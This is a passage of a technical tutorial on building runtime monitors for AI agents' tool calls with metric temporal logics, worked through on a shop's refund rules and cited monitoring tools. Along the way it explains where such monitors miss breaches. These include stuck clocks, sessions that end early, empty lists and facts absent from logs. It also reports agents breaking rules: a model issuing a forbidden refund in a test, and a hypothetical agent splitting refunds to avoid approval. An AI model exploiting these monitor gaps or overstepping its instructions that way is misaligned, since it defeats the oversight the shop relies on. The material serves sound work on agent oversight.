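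The window also determines how much of the log an auditor needs. *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure called future-reach, the time a monitor may have to wait before it can tell whether a formula holds at a given point. Future-reach is 24 hours for the part of R3 inside the ALWAYS, so an audit of Friday's refunds needs Saturday's log too. Nested windows add up, so if the agent must answer a complaint within 24 hours and send a survey within 48 hours of the answer, the wait can last 72 hours.

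Adding a deadline can also make a breach detectable. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rule that requests be granted "eventually" and another that they be granted "within 5 time units". R4 has no deadline, so an unanswered complaint is not a definite violation while the trace can continue.

### Telling the monitor that time has passed

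Closing the order exposed the breach on o58 only because of the event's timestamp, since closing has no role in R3. If the agent had left the order open and no further events had been logged, an event-driven monitor would still have reported "undecided" a week later. The problem gets worse if the shop runs a separate copy of the monitor for each order, because the copy for o42 receives no events after hour 10. Each copy needs a source for the current time other than its order's events.

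Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, therefore give the monitor both the events so far and the current time. One of their examples requires event a in the first 10 time units and forbids event b in the first 20. After a at time 3 and an irrelevant event at time 7, the formula is undecided. If no other event occurs, it is satisfied at time 22. For some classes of formula, they can also compute the shortest time that must pass before a final verdict is possible. With only the o42 refund outstanding, no final verdict on R3 is possible before hour 34, so there is no point in querying the monitor about it sooner.

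The designer must still decide when the monitor checks the time. *Control of Timed Discrete Event Systems with Ticked Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2019) adds tick events to the trace and measures a time window by counting them. This is simple, but it is accurate only if the ticks are frequent enough. With one tick an hour, a confirmation sent almost 25 hours after the refund can still fall within 24 ticks. Like any extra event, a tick can also change the verdict on a rule that uses NEXT or PREVIOUS.

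*Event-Based Runtime Checking of Timed LTL* (Kristoffersen, Pedersen and Andersen, 2003) addresses business software, where transactions take milliseconds and payment terms run for months. A tick every millisecond would mean 86.4 million ticks for a single 24-hour window. The paper's monitor instead calculates when a deadline could next change the verdict and sets a timer for that time. After the shop's third refund, the open deadlines are hours 27, 30 and 34, so the monitor sets the timer for hour 27. The confirmation at hour 20 removes that deadline, and the monitor moves the timer to hour 30. Just after hour 30, it reports o58 without waiting for the agent to close the order. The timer has to go off after the deadline because a confirmation at exactly hour 30 would be on time.

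All these methods assume that time eventually passes every deadline. Ho and colleagues describe an endless trace with events at times 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which never reaches time 2, so a deadline at time 2 or later never passes. Real logs do not look like this, but a stuck clock on a logging server has the same effect, because every deadline stays open and the monitor reports no violations.

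### An approval that expires

Suppose the shop decides that a manager's approval is good for eight hours:

`ALWAYS (refund → ONCE[0,8] approve)`

Without variables, the approval at hour 2 covers all three refunds. The third, at hour 10, passes only because the window includes its endpoint. If the handbook says "less than eight hours", the author has to exclude it. To let managers withdraw an approval before it expires, the author can put the window on SINCE:

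`ALWAYS (refund → ((NOT revoke) SINCE[0,8] approve))`

A waiting period is the reverse of an expiry period. A shop might block refunds for 48 hours after a customer changes their bank details, to stop thieves from redirecting money. The formula for this rule is `ALWAYS (refund → NOT ONCE[0,48] change_details)`.

A gate can enforce all three rules, because their windows lie in the past. Ulus (2026), in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic Using Sequential Networks*, leaves future operators out of online monitoring because a delayed verdict may be too late to act on. This restriction is right for a gate but too strict for an office, where a report on a missed deadline is still useful the next morning. No gate can enforce R3, because the agent breaches it by not making a call. The nearest substitute is a warning. A second formula with `EVENTUALLY[0,20] confirm` and a timer would have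 flagged o58 just after hour 26, leaving almost four hours to send the confirmation.

An author who has only a past-time monitor can turn R3 around and forbid any refund from staying unconfirmed for more than 24 hours. With timestamps in whole hours, that is

`ALWAYS (NOT ((NOT confirm) SINCE[25,∞) refund))`

This version depends on ticks. If the first event after the deadline is the late confirmation, `NOT confirm` is false and the monitor doesn't report the breach. Placing a tick at the start of each hour, before that hour's other events, prevents this.

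### What the monitor stores for a window

For `ONCE[0,8] approve`, the monitor only has to store the time of the latest approval. If that approval is too old, so are all the others. A window that starts later takes more memory. If approvals take effect only after two hours, the condition becomes `ONCE[2,8] approve`. A new approval cannot replace an older one, because it is not valid yet. The monitor therefore has to store the time of every approval from the last two hours, as well as the latest one before that. Kristoffersen and colleagues give an extreme case, a rule that one event must follow another after exactly 1,000 time units. To check it, a monitor may have to store 500 starting times at once.

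Ulus reduces this overhead by storing future times instead of past events. When a manager approves a refund at hour 2 under `ONCE[2,8] approve`, the monitor marks hours 4 to 10 as covered. When a refund arrives, the monitor checks whether the current hour is marked. When approvals are close together, their marked hours merge into one interval, so a burst of approvals can take no more memory than a single one.

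Deadlines are harder because the monitor has to wait. Basin and colleagues explain that earlier monitors put events in a queue until enough time has passed to decide whether the formula holds for each one. In the worst case, the queue holds every event in the window. At 1,000 events an hour, a 24-hour window requires storing about 24,000 events, and ten times the traffic requires ten times the memory. Such a monitor is most likely to run out of memory on an unusually busy day, when its reports may matter most.

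Their own method, which they call almost event-rate independent, avoids the queue by changing what the monitor reports. Suppose the agent pays 500 refunds in the same hour and has not yet confirmed any of them. Under the version of R3 without variables, all 500 depend on whether a confirmation comes in the next 24 hours, so they will all get the same verdict. The monitor keeps the first refund and reports that each of the others will get the same verdict as the first. With whole-hour timestamps, an outstanding refund can have between 0 and 24 hours left, so the monitor stores at most 25 different conditions, however many refunds there are. The method is only "almost" independent because the position numbers that identify events within the same hour get slightly longer as traffic grows. Someone who wants only the violations can ignore the "same verdict" reports, because the earliest violating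 event always gets a direct verdict.

Basin and colleagues tested their tool, Aerial, on streams of 100 to 100,000 events per time unit. Its memory use stayed constant, while that of two established tools grew. In a separate test with formulas of increasing size, Aerial needed 12 MB for the largest, compared with 100 MB for MonPoly, the monitor that Kekatos and colleagues ran on agent traces. However, the comparison used formulas without variables, the only kind Aerial supports. The merging also helps much less when each refund needs its own confirmation, because 500 refunds for 500 orders then need 500 different events.

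### Time at events and continuous time

So far, formulas have been true or false only at logged events. Ho and colleagues contrast this pointwise semantics with a continuous one, in which formulas are also true or false between events. The same formula and log can produce different verdicts under the two semantics.

Take the rule that the agent must check the complaints inbox at least every eight hours:

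`ALWAYS (ONCE[0,8] check)`

Suppose the trace contains only two events, inbox checks at hour 0 and hour 12. At both events the agent has just checked the inbox, so the pointwise verdict on the finished trace is "satisfied". In continuous time the rule is violated, because at hour 9, for example, the last check was nine hours ago. The pointwise verdict can also change even if the agent does nothing different. If a customer writes in at hour 10, the trace gains an event at which the formula is false, and the verdict becomes "violated".

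R3 gives the same result under either reading, since refunds and confirmations happen only at logged events. The pointwise reading suits most rules about tool calls. Rules about inactivity, such as the inbox rule, need either a continuous-time monitor or regular ticks, which add points at which the formula can be false.

### Business days and time zones

"Confirm within two business days" has no fixed length in hours. For a refund at 4 p.m. on a Monday, it means 48 hours. For one at 4 p.m. on a Friday, it means 96 hours, or 120 if the following Monday is a public holiday. A metric temporal logic (MTL) window has constant endpoints, so no single window fits all three cases.

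The usual way out is to compute the due date outside the formula. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), which concerns vehicles and roadside infrastructure, deals with a time limit that varies with the request. The logging code works out the absolute deadline and records it as part of the request event, and the check is then a comparison of two times. For the shop, every refund event would carry a due date. Alternatively, a scheduler can add a `due` event to the trace when an order's time runs out. The deadline then becomes an ordering rule with no window, again checked order by order:

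`ALWAYS (refund → ((NOT due) UNTIL confirm))`

In both versions the calendar program determines who is late, and the temporal formula cannot detect its errors. The program needs its own tests with weekends, holidays and refunds paid after closing time. Someone also has to decide whether the two days end at the same time of day as the refund or at the close of business.

The window can also count tick events. If the shop emits one tick per hour, and only during opening hours, `EVENTUALLY[0,16] confirm` means that the confirmation must come within 16 working hours. Rules that count ordinary hours then need a separate clock.

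"24 hours" and "the same time tomorrow" differ when the clocks change. If a customer gets a refund at 10 a.m. on the Saturday before clocks go forward, 24 hours later is 11 a.m. on Sunday. Logs in local time cause a worse problem in autumn, when an hour repeats and timestamps run backwards. MTL monitors assume that timestamps never decrease, so logs should use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), with local time kept for calendar calculations. A deadline such as "by the end of the day" also needs a stated time zone, because the customer and the shop may be on different dates.

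### Clocks that disagree and events that arrive late

The approval system and the payment system may run on different clocks. If the payment clock is a minute fast, a refund made 7 hours, 59 minutes and 30 seconds after its approval appears to be 30 seconds too late. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024) allows for this by treating each timestamp as uncertain by a margin ε. If ε is five minutes, a recorded gap of eight hours could be anything from 7 hours 50 minutes to 8 hours 10 minutes, so it is impossible to tell from the logs whether the approval had expired. The method gives such cases a separate "inconclusive" verdict, which later events cannot change. The 17-hour gap for o41 is so far from its limit that the same error makes no difference.

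Delivery delays can produce false alarms too. Suppose the agent had confirmed the o58 refund at hour 29, but the email system had not passed on the log entry until hour 33. A monitor that reported a violation at hour 31 would have been wrong. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes a monitor that handles delayed and lost messages, using a third truth value for whatever the missing messages leave undecided. A simpler remedy is to wait a fixed time after each deadline before raising the alarm, which works only if entries rarely arrive later than that.

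### When the 24 hours begin

R3 does not specify a starting point. The formula above measures time from when the agent pays the refund, but a customer might count from their request, and a manager from the approval. Suppose a manager approves a refund at hour 2, the agent pays it at hour 20, and the confirmation goes out at hour 30, which is 10 hours after the payment and 28 hours after the approval.

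Changing the formula to `ALWAYS (approve → EVENTUALLY[0,24] confirm)` starts the clock at the approval, but it also requires a confirmation for approved refunds that the agent never paid. To start the clock at the approval only for refunds that are paid, the formula has to mention the approval, the payment and the confirmation. The clock can't start at the request, because the shop's trace doesn't record requests. The agent benchmarks that Kekatos and colleagues replayed have no timestamps in their recordings, so the deadline couldn't be checked there from any starting point.

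### Deadlines that outlive the session

An agent's session may last minutes, while R3's time window lasts a day. If the session in which the agent paid the o42 refund ends at hour 31 and the monitor treats the trace as finished, it counts the outstanding EVENTUALLY as false and reports an R3 violation for that order with three hours still to go. Raha and colleagues use an optimistic reading for unfinished traces, under which a deadline beyond the end of the recording counts as met, so o42 would pass even if nobody ever confirmed the refund. Basin and colleagues point out that one earlier MTL algorithm evaluates every event as though the trace stopped there, so it reports a violation even when the next event fulfils the duty. A rule author should test a new tool for this problem with a confirmation that arrives one event after the refund.

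It is better to keep the deadline open after the session ends. The monitor can save each unconfirmed refund and its due time in a database, and a scheduler can check each refund when it is due. Another session or a human colleague may send the confirmation at hour 33, so the monitor has to read events from all of these sources. The natural trace for R3 is therefore the history of an order across all its sessions.

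## Writing rules about particular people, records and amounts

R2 requires a manager's approval for the particular order that the agent refunds. The nearest formula without variables is

`ALWAYS (large_refund → ONCE approve)`

where `large_refund` is true at every refund above $500. In the shop's trace, manager m3 approves a refund for o41 at hour 2, and `ONCE approve` is true from then on. The formula therefore accepts the $700 refund for o58 at hour 6, although no manager approved it.

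An author could give each order its own event names, such as `approve_o58`, and write a separate formula for each order. But that takes a complete list of orders in advance, and a shop receives new ones every day. A variable avoids the problem, because it can stand for any order and keeps its value from one event to another:

`ALWAYS FORALL c, o, a. ((refund(c,o,a) AND a > 500) → ONCE EXISTS m. approve(m,o))`

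Under R2, whenever the agent refunds an amount a above $500 to customer c for order o, some manager m must already have approved that order. The refund at hour 3 is for order o41, which a manager approved at hour 2, so it complies. The refund at hour 6 is for order o58, and the trace contains no approval for that order, so the agent has broken R2. The rule doesn't apply to the refund at hour 10 because it is only $450.

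### The syntax and meaning of MFOTL

The formula above is written in metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). A rule writer starts with a signature, which lists the event names and the type of each argument, such as `refund(string,string,int)`. Formulas combine events, whose arguments are variables or constants, with comparisons such as `a > 500`, the usual connectives, the quantifiers EXISTS and FORALL, and the temporal operators with their time windows.

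A formula is true or false at a position in the trace and under an assignment, which gives every variable a value:

- `approve(m,o)` is true if the event at that position is an approval whose arguments equal the values of m and o.
- `a > 500` depends only on the value of a.
- `EXISTS x. p` is true if p is true for at least one value of x, and `FORALL x. p` if p is true for every value. The other variables keep their values.
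- The temporal operators and their windows work as in MTL. PREVIOUS and NEXT can take a window too, which limits the time between the two events.

Events link up because the assignment stays the same while the operators move through the trace. R1 needs one such link, from the customer whose order the agent opens to the customer it verified:

`ALWAYS FORALL c, o. (open(c,o) → ONCE verify(c))`

The agent verified c7 before opening o41, so it complies with R1 at hour 1. At hour 5 it breaks R1 by opening an order for c9, whom it never verified.

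Variables also fix the earlier formulas that needed them. With `refund(c,o,a) → EVENTUALLY[0,24] confirm(c,o)` inside the quantifiers, each confirmation counts only for its own order, as R3 requires. One confirmation would still count for two refunds on the same order, unless each refund has its own number in the log. The rule that two different managers must approve a payment becomes `EXISTS m1, m2. (ONCE approve(m1,o) AND ONCE approve(m2,o) AND NOT m1 = m2)`. A formula that refers only to "some approval" cannot express this rule.

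In *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies*, Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues (2014) use this logic to formalise a clause of a US financial privacy law. The clause lets a bank pass a customer's personal information to an unaffiliated company only if the bank has already notified the customer or notifies them within 30 days. The formula uses `ONCE` for the earlier notice and `EVENTUALLY[0,30]` for the later one, with shared variables to ensure that the notice concerns the same customer, company and kind of information as the disclosure.

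*Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates the signature from each agent's permitted actions and requires agents to send one another structured messages instead of free text. One of its rules allows outreach messages to patients only if a database query occurred in the past hour. The formula puts the query's search terms under EXISTS because their values do not matter.

Standard MFOTL events have a flat list of arguments, but tool calls often contain nested data, such as a refund with a list of returned items. Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider extend the logic with records and other complex types. Their monitor directly reads traces in JSON, a common format for tool calls.

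### Counts and sums over a time window

R5 limits each customer to $1,000 in refunds in any 30 days. LTL can count to a fixed number, for example by using nested operators to express "at most two refunds", but it cannot add up amounts. Adding only variables and arithmetic partly solves this, because a formula can then test whether two refunds to the same customer total more than $1,000. That formula would miss three refunds of $400, and each additional refund would need another formula.

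MFOTL monitors therefore add aggregation operators, which work like totals in a database query. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, give a fraud rule that limits withdrawals over 30 days. R5 has the same structure, with 720 hours for the 30 days:

`ALWAYS FORALL c, s. ((s <- SUM a; c ONCE[0,720] (refund(c,o,a) AND tp(i))) → s ≤ 1000)`

The part after `ONCE[0,720]` collects the refunds of the last 30 days. `SUM a; c` adds up their amounts for each customer c to give the sum s. After the refund at hour 3, the table of sums has one row, $620 for c7. At hour 6 it gains a row with $700 for c9. At hour 10 the second refund to c7 raises that customer's sum to $1,070, and the agent breaks R5.

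The condition `tp(i)` attaches the position i to each refund. MFOTL works with sets, which hold no duplicates, so without `tp(i)` three refunds of $400 for the same order would count as one. Even with `tp(i)`, two identical refunds at the same position would count as one, so if a log groups simultaneous events, each refund also needs its own number.

Basin and colleagues test their version on a log in which Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30. MonPoly reports Alice at the second withdrawal, with a total of $12,000. It does not report Charlie, who withdraws a total of $11,000, because Charlie's two withdrawals are 40 days apart and so do not exceed the 30-day limit.

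The sum for c7 is still $1,070 when the agent confirms a refund at hour 20 and closes an order at hour 31. The condition inside the ALWAYS is false at both events too, and stays false until the first refund leaves the window. An author who wants one report per overpayment can add the condition that the current event is a refund to c.

MonPoly also offers counts, minimums, maximums, averages and medians. When a rule groups refunds by customer, a customer with no refunds in the window gets no row, as in a database query, so a test for a count of zero never succeeds. The rule's author has to write "no refunds" with NOT and ONCE instead.

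An agent could avoid the approval that R2 requires by splitting a $700 refund into two payments of $350. To prevent this, the rule can group the sum by order instead of by customer and require approval once that sum exceeds $500. The handbook does not mention split payments, so its owner has to decide whether R2 covers them.

### Formulas that MonPoly rejects

MonPoly does not search for compliance. It takes the negation of the rule inside the ALWAYS and looks for values that make this negation true, since those values identify the violations. For R2 the input is

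`refund(c,o,a) AND a > 500 AND NOT ONCE EXISTS m. approve(m,o)`

The tool evaluates the formula from the inside out and keeps a table of values for each part.

| Part of the formula | @3 | @6 | @10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund(c,o,a)` | c7, o41, 620 | c9, o58, 700 | c7, o42, 450 |
| `refund(c,o,a) AND a > 500` | c7, o41, 620 | c9, o58, 700 | empty |
| `ONCE EXISTS m. approve(m,o)` | o41 | o41 | o41 |
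| Whole formula | empty | c9, o58, 700 | empty |

The last row is the output, and it names the customer, the order and the amount.

This method works only if every table is finite. On its own, `NOT ONCE EXISTS m. approve(m,o)` is true of every order except o41, including order numbers that the shop has never issued. Variables can take infinitely many values, so the table would be infinite, and MonPoly rejects a formula that needs it. MonPoly accepts the same negation when it is joined to `refund(c,o,a)` with AND, because the tool then only has to remove the refunds for approved orders from a finite table.

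Database researchers call formulas of the acceptable kind safe-range. MonPoly checks the condition from the formula's structure before it reads any events:

- A negated part may contain free variables (those not under a quantifier) only next to a positive part that supplies their values, as in `p AND NOT q`, `(NOT q) SINCE p` or `(NOT q) UNTIL p`.
- Both sides of an OR must have the same free variables. In `verify(c) OR approve(m,o)`, a verified customer would go with every conceivable manager and order.
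- Every operator that looks forward must have a finite window.

A "safe" formula in this sense need not be a safety rule, as Huerta y Munive (2022) warns in *Relaxing safety for metric first-order temporal logic via dynamic free variables*. When MonPoly rejects a formula, it reports "not monitorable", which here means only that the formula failed this check.

Suppose an author leaves out the quantifier for the manager in R2:

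`refund(c,o,a) AND a > 500 AND NOT ONCE approve(m,o)`

MonPoly rejects this formula because nothing supplies values for m. Even if MonPoly accepted it, the properly approved refund for o41 would count as a violation, because at hour 3 the formula is true for every m except m3. In effect, it requires every manager to approve every large refund. Putting `EXISTS m.` directly before `approve(m,o)` satisfies MonPoly's check and restores the intended meaning.

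Basin and colleagues make the same mistake with a rule that a manager must approve every published report within six days. Their first formula covers all managers. MonPoly cannot rewrite its negation into an acceptable form, so they do it by hand, with EXISTS around the approval. The two formulas are not equivalent, because the first, read literally, requires approval from every manager and the second from just one, which is surely what the policy means. Anyone whose formula is rejected should therefore reconsider what it means before looking for a form that the tool accepts.

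By default, MonPoly also assumes that nothing happens after the end of a log, so with R3 it would report the outstanding o42 confirmation as missed. A command-line option changes this.

### Tools that accept more formulas

*A Scalable Querying Scheme for Memory-efficient Runtime Models with History* (2020) describes a comparison with MonPoly that covers only one of two properties, because the other uses negation in a way that MonPoly does not allow.

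Huerta y Munive extends VeriMon, an MFOTL monitor with a machine-checked proof of correctness, to accept more formulas. Earlier versions rejected the operator "at every past event in this window" whenever its formula had free variables. Suppose the shop logs each day which customers are on a fraud hold, and a rule concerns customers who were on hold at every event between one and seven days ago. If the log has no events in that period, the condition is true for every possible value, whether or not it names a real customer. The new version represents this case as a table with one row and no columns, which means "true whatever the values". A proof in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant shows that the new version accepts every formula the older versions accepted, and some they rejected.

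In *Efficient Evaluation of Arbitrary Relational Calculus Queries*, Raszyk, Basin and colleagues (2022) take another approach for ordinary databases, translating any query into two safe-range ones. The first tests whether the original query has a finite answer on the current data, and the second computes that answer if it does. A query can therefore run whenever its answer is finite, even if its structure does not guarantee this. Huerta y Munive mentions an extension to temporal formulas, which in 2022 had no formal proof and had not been added to VeriMon.

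Other monitors represent infinite tables directly. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008) do this with automata in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* and allow negation anywhere, but the later MonPoly paper describes the loss of speed as significant. DejaVu, a monitor for past-time rules, uses binary decision diagrams (compressed truth tables) and needs no safe-range check. According to *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* (2019), such diagrams handle "equal" and "not equal" efficiently but not "less than". A rule author could avoid the comparison in R2 by having the event mapping mark refunds above $500 as a separate event.

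If several tools can check the same rule, they should give the same verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues checked the recorded tool calls of a benchmark called STAC against one past-time rule with variables. VeriMon's verified algorithm, which MonPoly includes as an option, and DejaVu both reported 347 violations. The two use quite different methods, so a programming error in either is unlikely to explain the result. However, both would repeat any mistake in the rule or the event mapping.

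### Linking events without MFOTL

Some agent monitors handle data more simply. Elkoussy and Perez expand each quantifier over a list of values from the trace. For R1, a program could list the customers whose orders the agent opened, c7 and c9, and check a copy of the rule for each, which passes for c7 and fails for c9. The list is finite, so negation needs no restrictions.

The verdict then depends on where the list comes from. If the program listed the customers the agent verified, the list would contain only c7, and R1 would pass. An empty list makes any FORALL rule pass. Elkoussy and Perez encountered this with a rule that every name, path or number in an agent's answer must appear in some tool's output. A stricter prompt raised the pass rate, but for the larger models most of the gain came from refusals, which contained nothing to check.

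Their ready-made conditions also check less than their names suggest. `Before(verify, open)` compares the first call of each tool and ignores the arguments, so it is true of the shop's trace despite the breach at hour 5. `CalledWith` does check arguments, but over the whole trace, so an approval for o58 would count even if it came after the refund. To require both the right order and matching values, as R1 and R2 do, an author has to write a custom condition in program code, which the framework allows. Such code could also compute the sum for R5, but it would then have to be checked as carefully as the formula.

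Xiao and colleagues store single values in named context fields and compare later calls with them. For example, a field could hold c7 after `verify(c7)`, and the monitor would then reject `open(c9,o58)` because c9 is a different customer. Every condition depends only on the current event and the stored values, so the formula needs no variables and still compiles to an ordinary automaton.

This suits a session with one customer, but a field holds only one value at a time. Suppose a manager approves o41 and then o58 before the agent pays either refund. If the field keeps the latest approved order, it holds o58, and the monitor blocks the legitimate refund for o41. In Xiao and colleagues' refund example, an approval must come before any refund and no refund may exceed $42, but the approval isn't linked to an account. One approval would therefore permit refunds to any number of accounts. Their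 counters track session-wide quantities, such as the number of calls to a tool, and the conditions they list don't include a total for each customer, so R5 would require an extension.

### Facts that are missing from the trace

R6 allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. None of these monitoring methods can check R6 on the shop's trace, because `refund(c,o,a)` does not include where the money went and no event records how the customer paid, so any of the three refunds could be a breach. The destination could be added to the refund event, but the original payment method is in the shop's order database, and the purchase may have been made months before the trace began.

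*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that can query such a database before a call runs. One of its examples is nearly identical to R6. In the test case, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it although its instructions forbade this. The paper's rule allows a refund if the proposed payment method matches the original one in the database, or if the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". The policy is stricter, since it requires a gift card to be in the customer's account already. The rule would therefore allow a refund to somebody else's gift card unless the refund tool itself checks the owner.

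A lookup can also strengthen R1. The formula for R1 doesn't check that the customer named in `open(c,o)` owns the order. If the agent verified c7 and then called `open(c7,o58)`, the call would satisfy R1, even though o58 belongs to c9. Kamath and colleagues' version looks up the order's owner and compares it with the customer the agent verified earlier.

The safe-range check is poorly suited to database lookups, because a monitor may be unable to list everything in a database and only able to look up a particular order. Chowdhury and colleagues deal with this by marking each argument of a condition as an input or an output. In `paid_with(o,p)`, the order o would be an input and the payment method p an output, so once a refund event supplies o, the lookup returns finitely many values of p. Their check lets one part of a formula supply the inputs for the next, whereas the safe-range check requires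 each part to have a finite table on its own.

Their check also tracks when the input becomes available. If a formula refers to past payment data for an order that appears only in today's refund, the monitor could not have prepared a table in advance, because nothing before the refund identified the order. It has to search the stored log when the refund arrives. Chowdhury and colleagues' algorithm builds tables where it can and searches the log elsewhere. They say several requirements of US health and financial privacy law need such a search.

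An audit adds a further difficulty, because the database may have changed since the refund. If a support worker has corrected an order's payment details, the same query gives a different answer, and the verdict changes with it. The shop can avoid this by logging the relevant facts before each refund, as `paid_with(o,p)` for the original method and `gift_card(c,p)` for a card in the customer's account. With the destination p added to the refund event, the violations of R6 are then the values that satisfy

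`refund(c,o,a,p) AND NOT ONCE paid_with(o,p) AND NOT ONCE gift_card(c,p)`

The two negations have to stay separate. The combined form, `NOT (ONCE paid_with(o,p) OR ONCE gift_card(c,p))`, has the same meaning but breaks the condition on OR, since one side has the variable o and the other has c.

Without a lookup or the extra events, an author can only leave the rule out. Xiao and colleagues did this when they scored customer-service agents on recorded runs. Their library contains the 37 rules that can be checked from tool names, arguments and call order. It omits rules that need facts from the database, so an agent could send every refund to the wrong account and still get a perfect score.

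## Checking when a monitor can reach a verdict

The agent broke R1 at hour 5, and a monitor can report the breach immediately. Complaint k1 has gone unanswered since hour 4, but a monitor still reports "undecided" for R4 at hour 31, and would do so a year later if nobody had answered. This difference comes from the formulas, so a rule writer can find it before the agent makes any calls.

### Good and bad prefixes

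A prefix is the part of a trace up to some event. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) follow Kupferman and Vardi in calling a prefix bad for a formula if every endless continuation violates the formula, and good if every endless continuation satisfies it. LTL3 is LTL with the three verdicts introduced earlier: "violated" on a bad prefix, "satisfied" on a good one and "undecided" on any other.

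For R1, the shop's trace becomes a bad prefix at its sixth event, when the agent opens c9's order. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, proves that later events never change a final verdict. A monitor for R1 as a whole therefore can't report anything new after hour 5, even if the agent opens ten more orders without verification. Tools such as MonPoly avoid this by checking the part inside the ALWAYS at every event, so they report each breach separately.

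The verdicts on the parts of a formula do not always determine the verdict on the whole. Before the first event, both halves of `EVENTUALLY refund OR EVENTUALLY (NOT refund)` are undecided, but the whole formula is already satisfied because the first event must either be a refund or not. Both halves of `EVENTUALLY refund OR EVENTUALLY complaint` are also undecided, and so is the whole formula. A program that checks the halves separately and then combines their verdicts will give both formulas the same verdict, so it will get one of them wrong. Amjad and colleagues avoid this problem by working out the full sets of good and bad prefixes for each part, which determine the sets for the whole formula.

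### Safety, guarantee and liveness

Good and bad prefixes give exact definitions of three kinds of rule:

- **Safety rule:** every trace that violates the rule has a bad prefix. R1, R2 and R5 are safety rules. So is R3, provided that time eventually passes every deadline.
- **Guarantee rule:** every trace that satisfies the rule has a good prefix. An example is "write a summary at some point". Guarantee rules are the mirror image of safety rules, and many papers call them co-safety rules.
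- **Liveness rule:** no prefix is bad, so the agent can always still comply. R4 is a liveness rule.

The classes overlap. "Write a summary at some point" is both a guarantee rule and a liveness rule, because a monitor can confirm that the agent has written a summary but can never rule out that it will write one later.

Alpern and Schneider proved in 1985 that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For any property P, the two parts are:

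- Safety part: the trace has no bad prefix for P.
- Liveness part: the trace satisfies P or has a bad prefix for P.

A trace satisfies P exactly when it meets two conditions. The first is that it has no bad prefix, meaning a prefix with no continuation that satisfies P. The second is that it either satisfies P or has a bad prefix. A trace that meets both conditions satisfies P, because the first condition rules out a bad prefix. A trace that satisfies P has no bad prefix, so it meets both. The first condition is a safety property because a monitor can detect any violation as soon as the bad prefix is complete. The second is a liveness property because every finite prefix can be extended to meet it. A bad prefix already does, and any other prefix has a continuation that satisfies P.

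Suppose the shop tightens R1 to require that the agent verify the customer in every session, before opening any order. The formula is `(NOT open) UNTIL verify`, which combines R1 with `EVENTUALLY verify`. While the session is running, a monitor can catch an agent that opens an order before verifying the customer, but not one that never verifies anybody and never opens an order.

### Two definitions of "monitorable"

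Under the older definition, a formula is monitorable if every prefix can be extended to a good or bad one, so a final verdict is always still possible. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix ugly if no extension is good or bad, so a formula is monitorable in this sense if it has no ugly prefixes. Bollig traces this notion to a 2006 paper by Pnueli and Zaks. Amjad and colleagues instead link Pnueli and Zaks to a weaker definition, which requires only at least one good or bad prefix. Readers comparing papers therefore need to check which definition each one uses.

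Amara and colleagues use a stricter definition. A formula is violation-monitorable if some monitor detects every run that violates it, satisfaction-monitorable if some monitor detects every run that satisfies it, and monitorable if at least one of these holds. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) proves that the violation-monitorable properties are exactly the safety properties and the satisfaction-monitorable properties are exactly the guarantee properties.

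The two definitions disagree about this rule: either the agent never exports data, or it eventually files a disclosure.

`ALWAYS (NOT export) OR EVENTUALLY disclose`

The rule meets the older definition because a disclosure can follow any prefix and would make the verdict final. It fails both parts of the stricter definition. If the agent exports data and never files a disclosure, it breaks the rule, but no prefix is bad because the agent could still file one. If the agent never does either, it complies, but no prefix is good because the agent could still export data.

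This rule has no bad prefixes, so its monitor can never report a violation, even if a paper or tool classes the rule as "monitorable". The formula is equivalent to `EVENTUALLY export → EVENTUALLY disclose`, the DECLARE template called responded existence, so a monitor for any rule written with that template can't report a violation until somebody declares the trace finished.

Other rules pass the older definition but let only some violations through. Suppose the agent must answer each complaint within 24 hours and send a survey at some point after the answer:

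`ALWAYS (complaint → EVENTUALLY[0,24] (answer AND EVENTUALLY survey))`

A late answer produces a bad prefix, and a new complaint could always go unanswered for a day, so a final verdict is always possible. But if the agent answers on time and never sends the survey, the monitor never reports the missing survey. Amara and colleagues use a formula of this form to argue for the stricter definition. Giving the survey its own deadline would make the whole rule a safety rule.

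The older definition also allows a monitor to miss violations. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (Diekert, Muscholl and Walukiewicz, 2015) requires only that a monitor never give a wrong verdict and always be able to reach one. If a rule combines R1 with a ban on two refunds in a row, a monitor that checks only for consecutive refunds qualifies, even though it never checks R1. Violation-monitorability is the right test for someone who wants alarms.

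R4 meets neither definition. After any prefix, the agent might answer every complaint, which satisfies the rule, or leave a new complaint unanswered forever, which violates it. No prefix is good or bad, so every prefix is ugly.

### A hierarchy checked in Isabelle

Amjad and colleagues arranged these and several other classes in a hierarchy and checked the proofs in Isabelle/HOL. The table lists the main classes from most to least demanding, with examples adapted to the shop.

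| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly monitorable | Every endless trace has a good or bad prefix | The first event is a verification |
| Safety | Every violating trace has a bad prefix | R1 |
| Guarantee | Every satisfying trace has a good prefix | The agent writes a summary at some point |
| Obligation | Built from safety and guarantee rules with AND and OR | The export rule |
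| Monitorable (older definition) | Every prefix extends to a good or bad one | R4, unless the shop shuts down at some point |
| Weakly monitorable | At least one good or bad prefix exists | R4, unless the first event marks the session as a test |

A rule is strongly monitorable exactly when it is both a safety rule and a guarantee rule. Neither the safety class nor the guarantee class contains the other, but otherwise each class contains all the classes above it and some further rules. R4 is in none of these classes.

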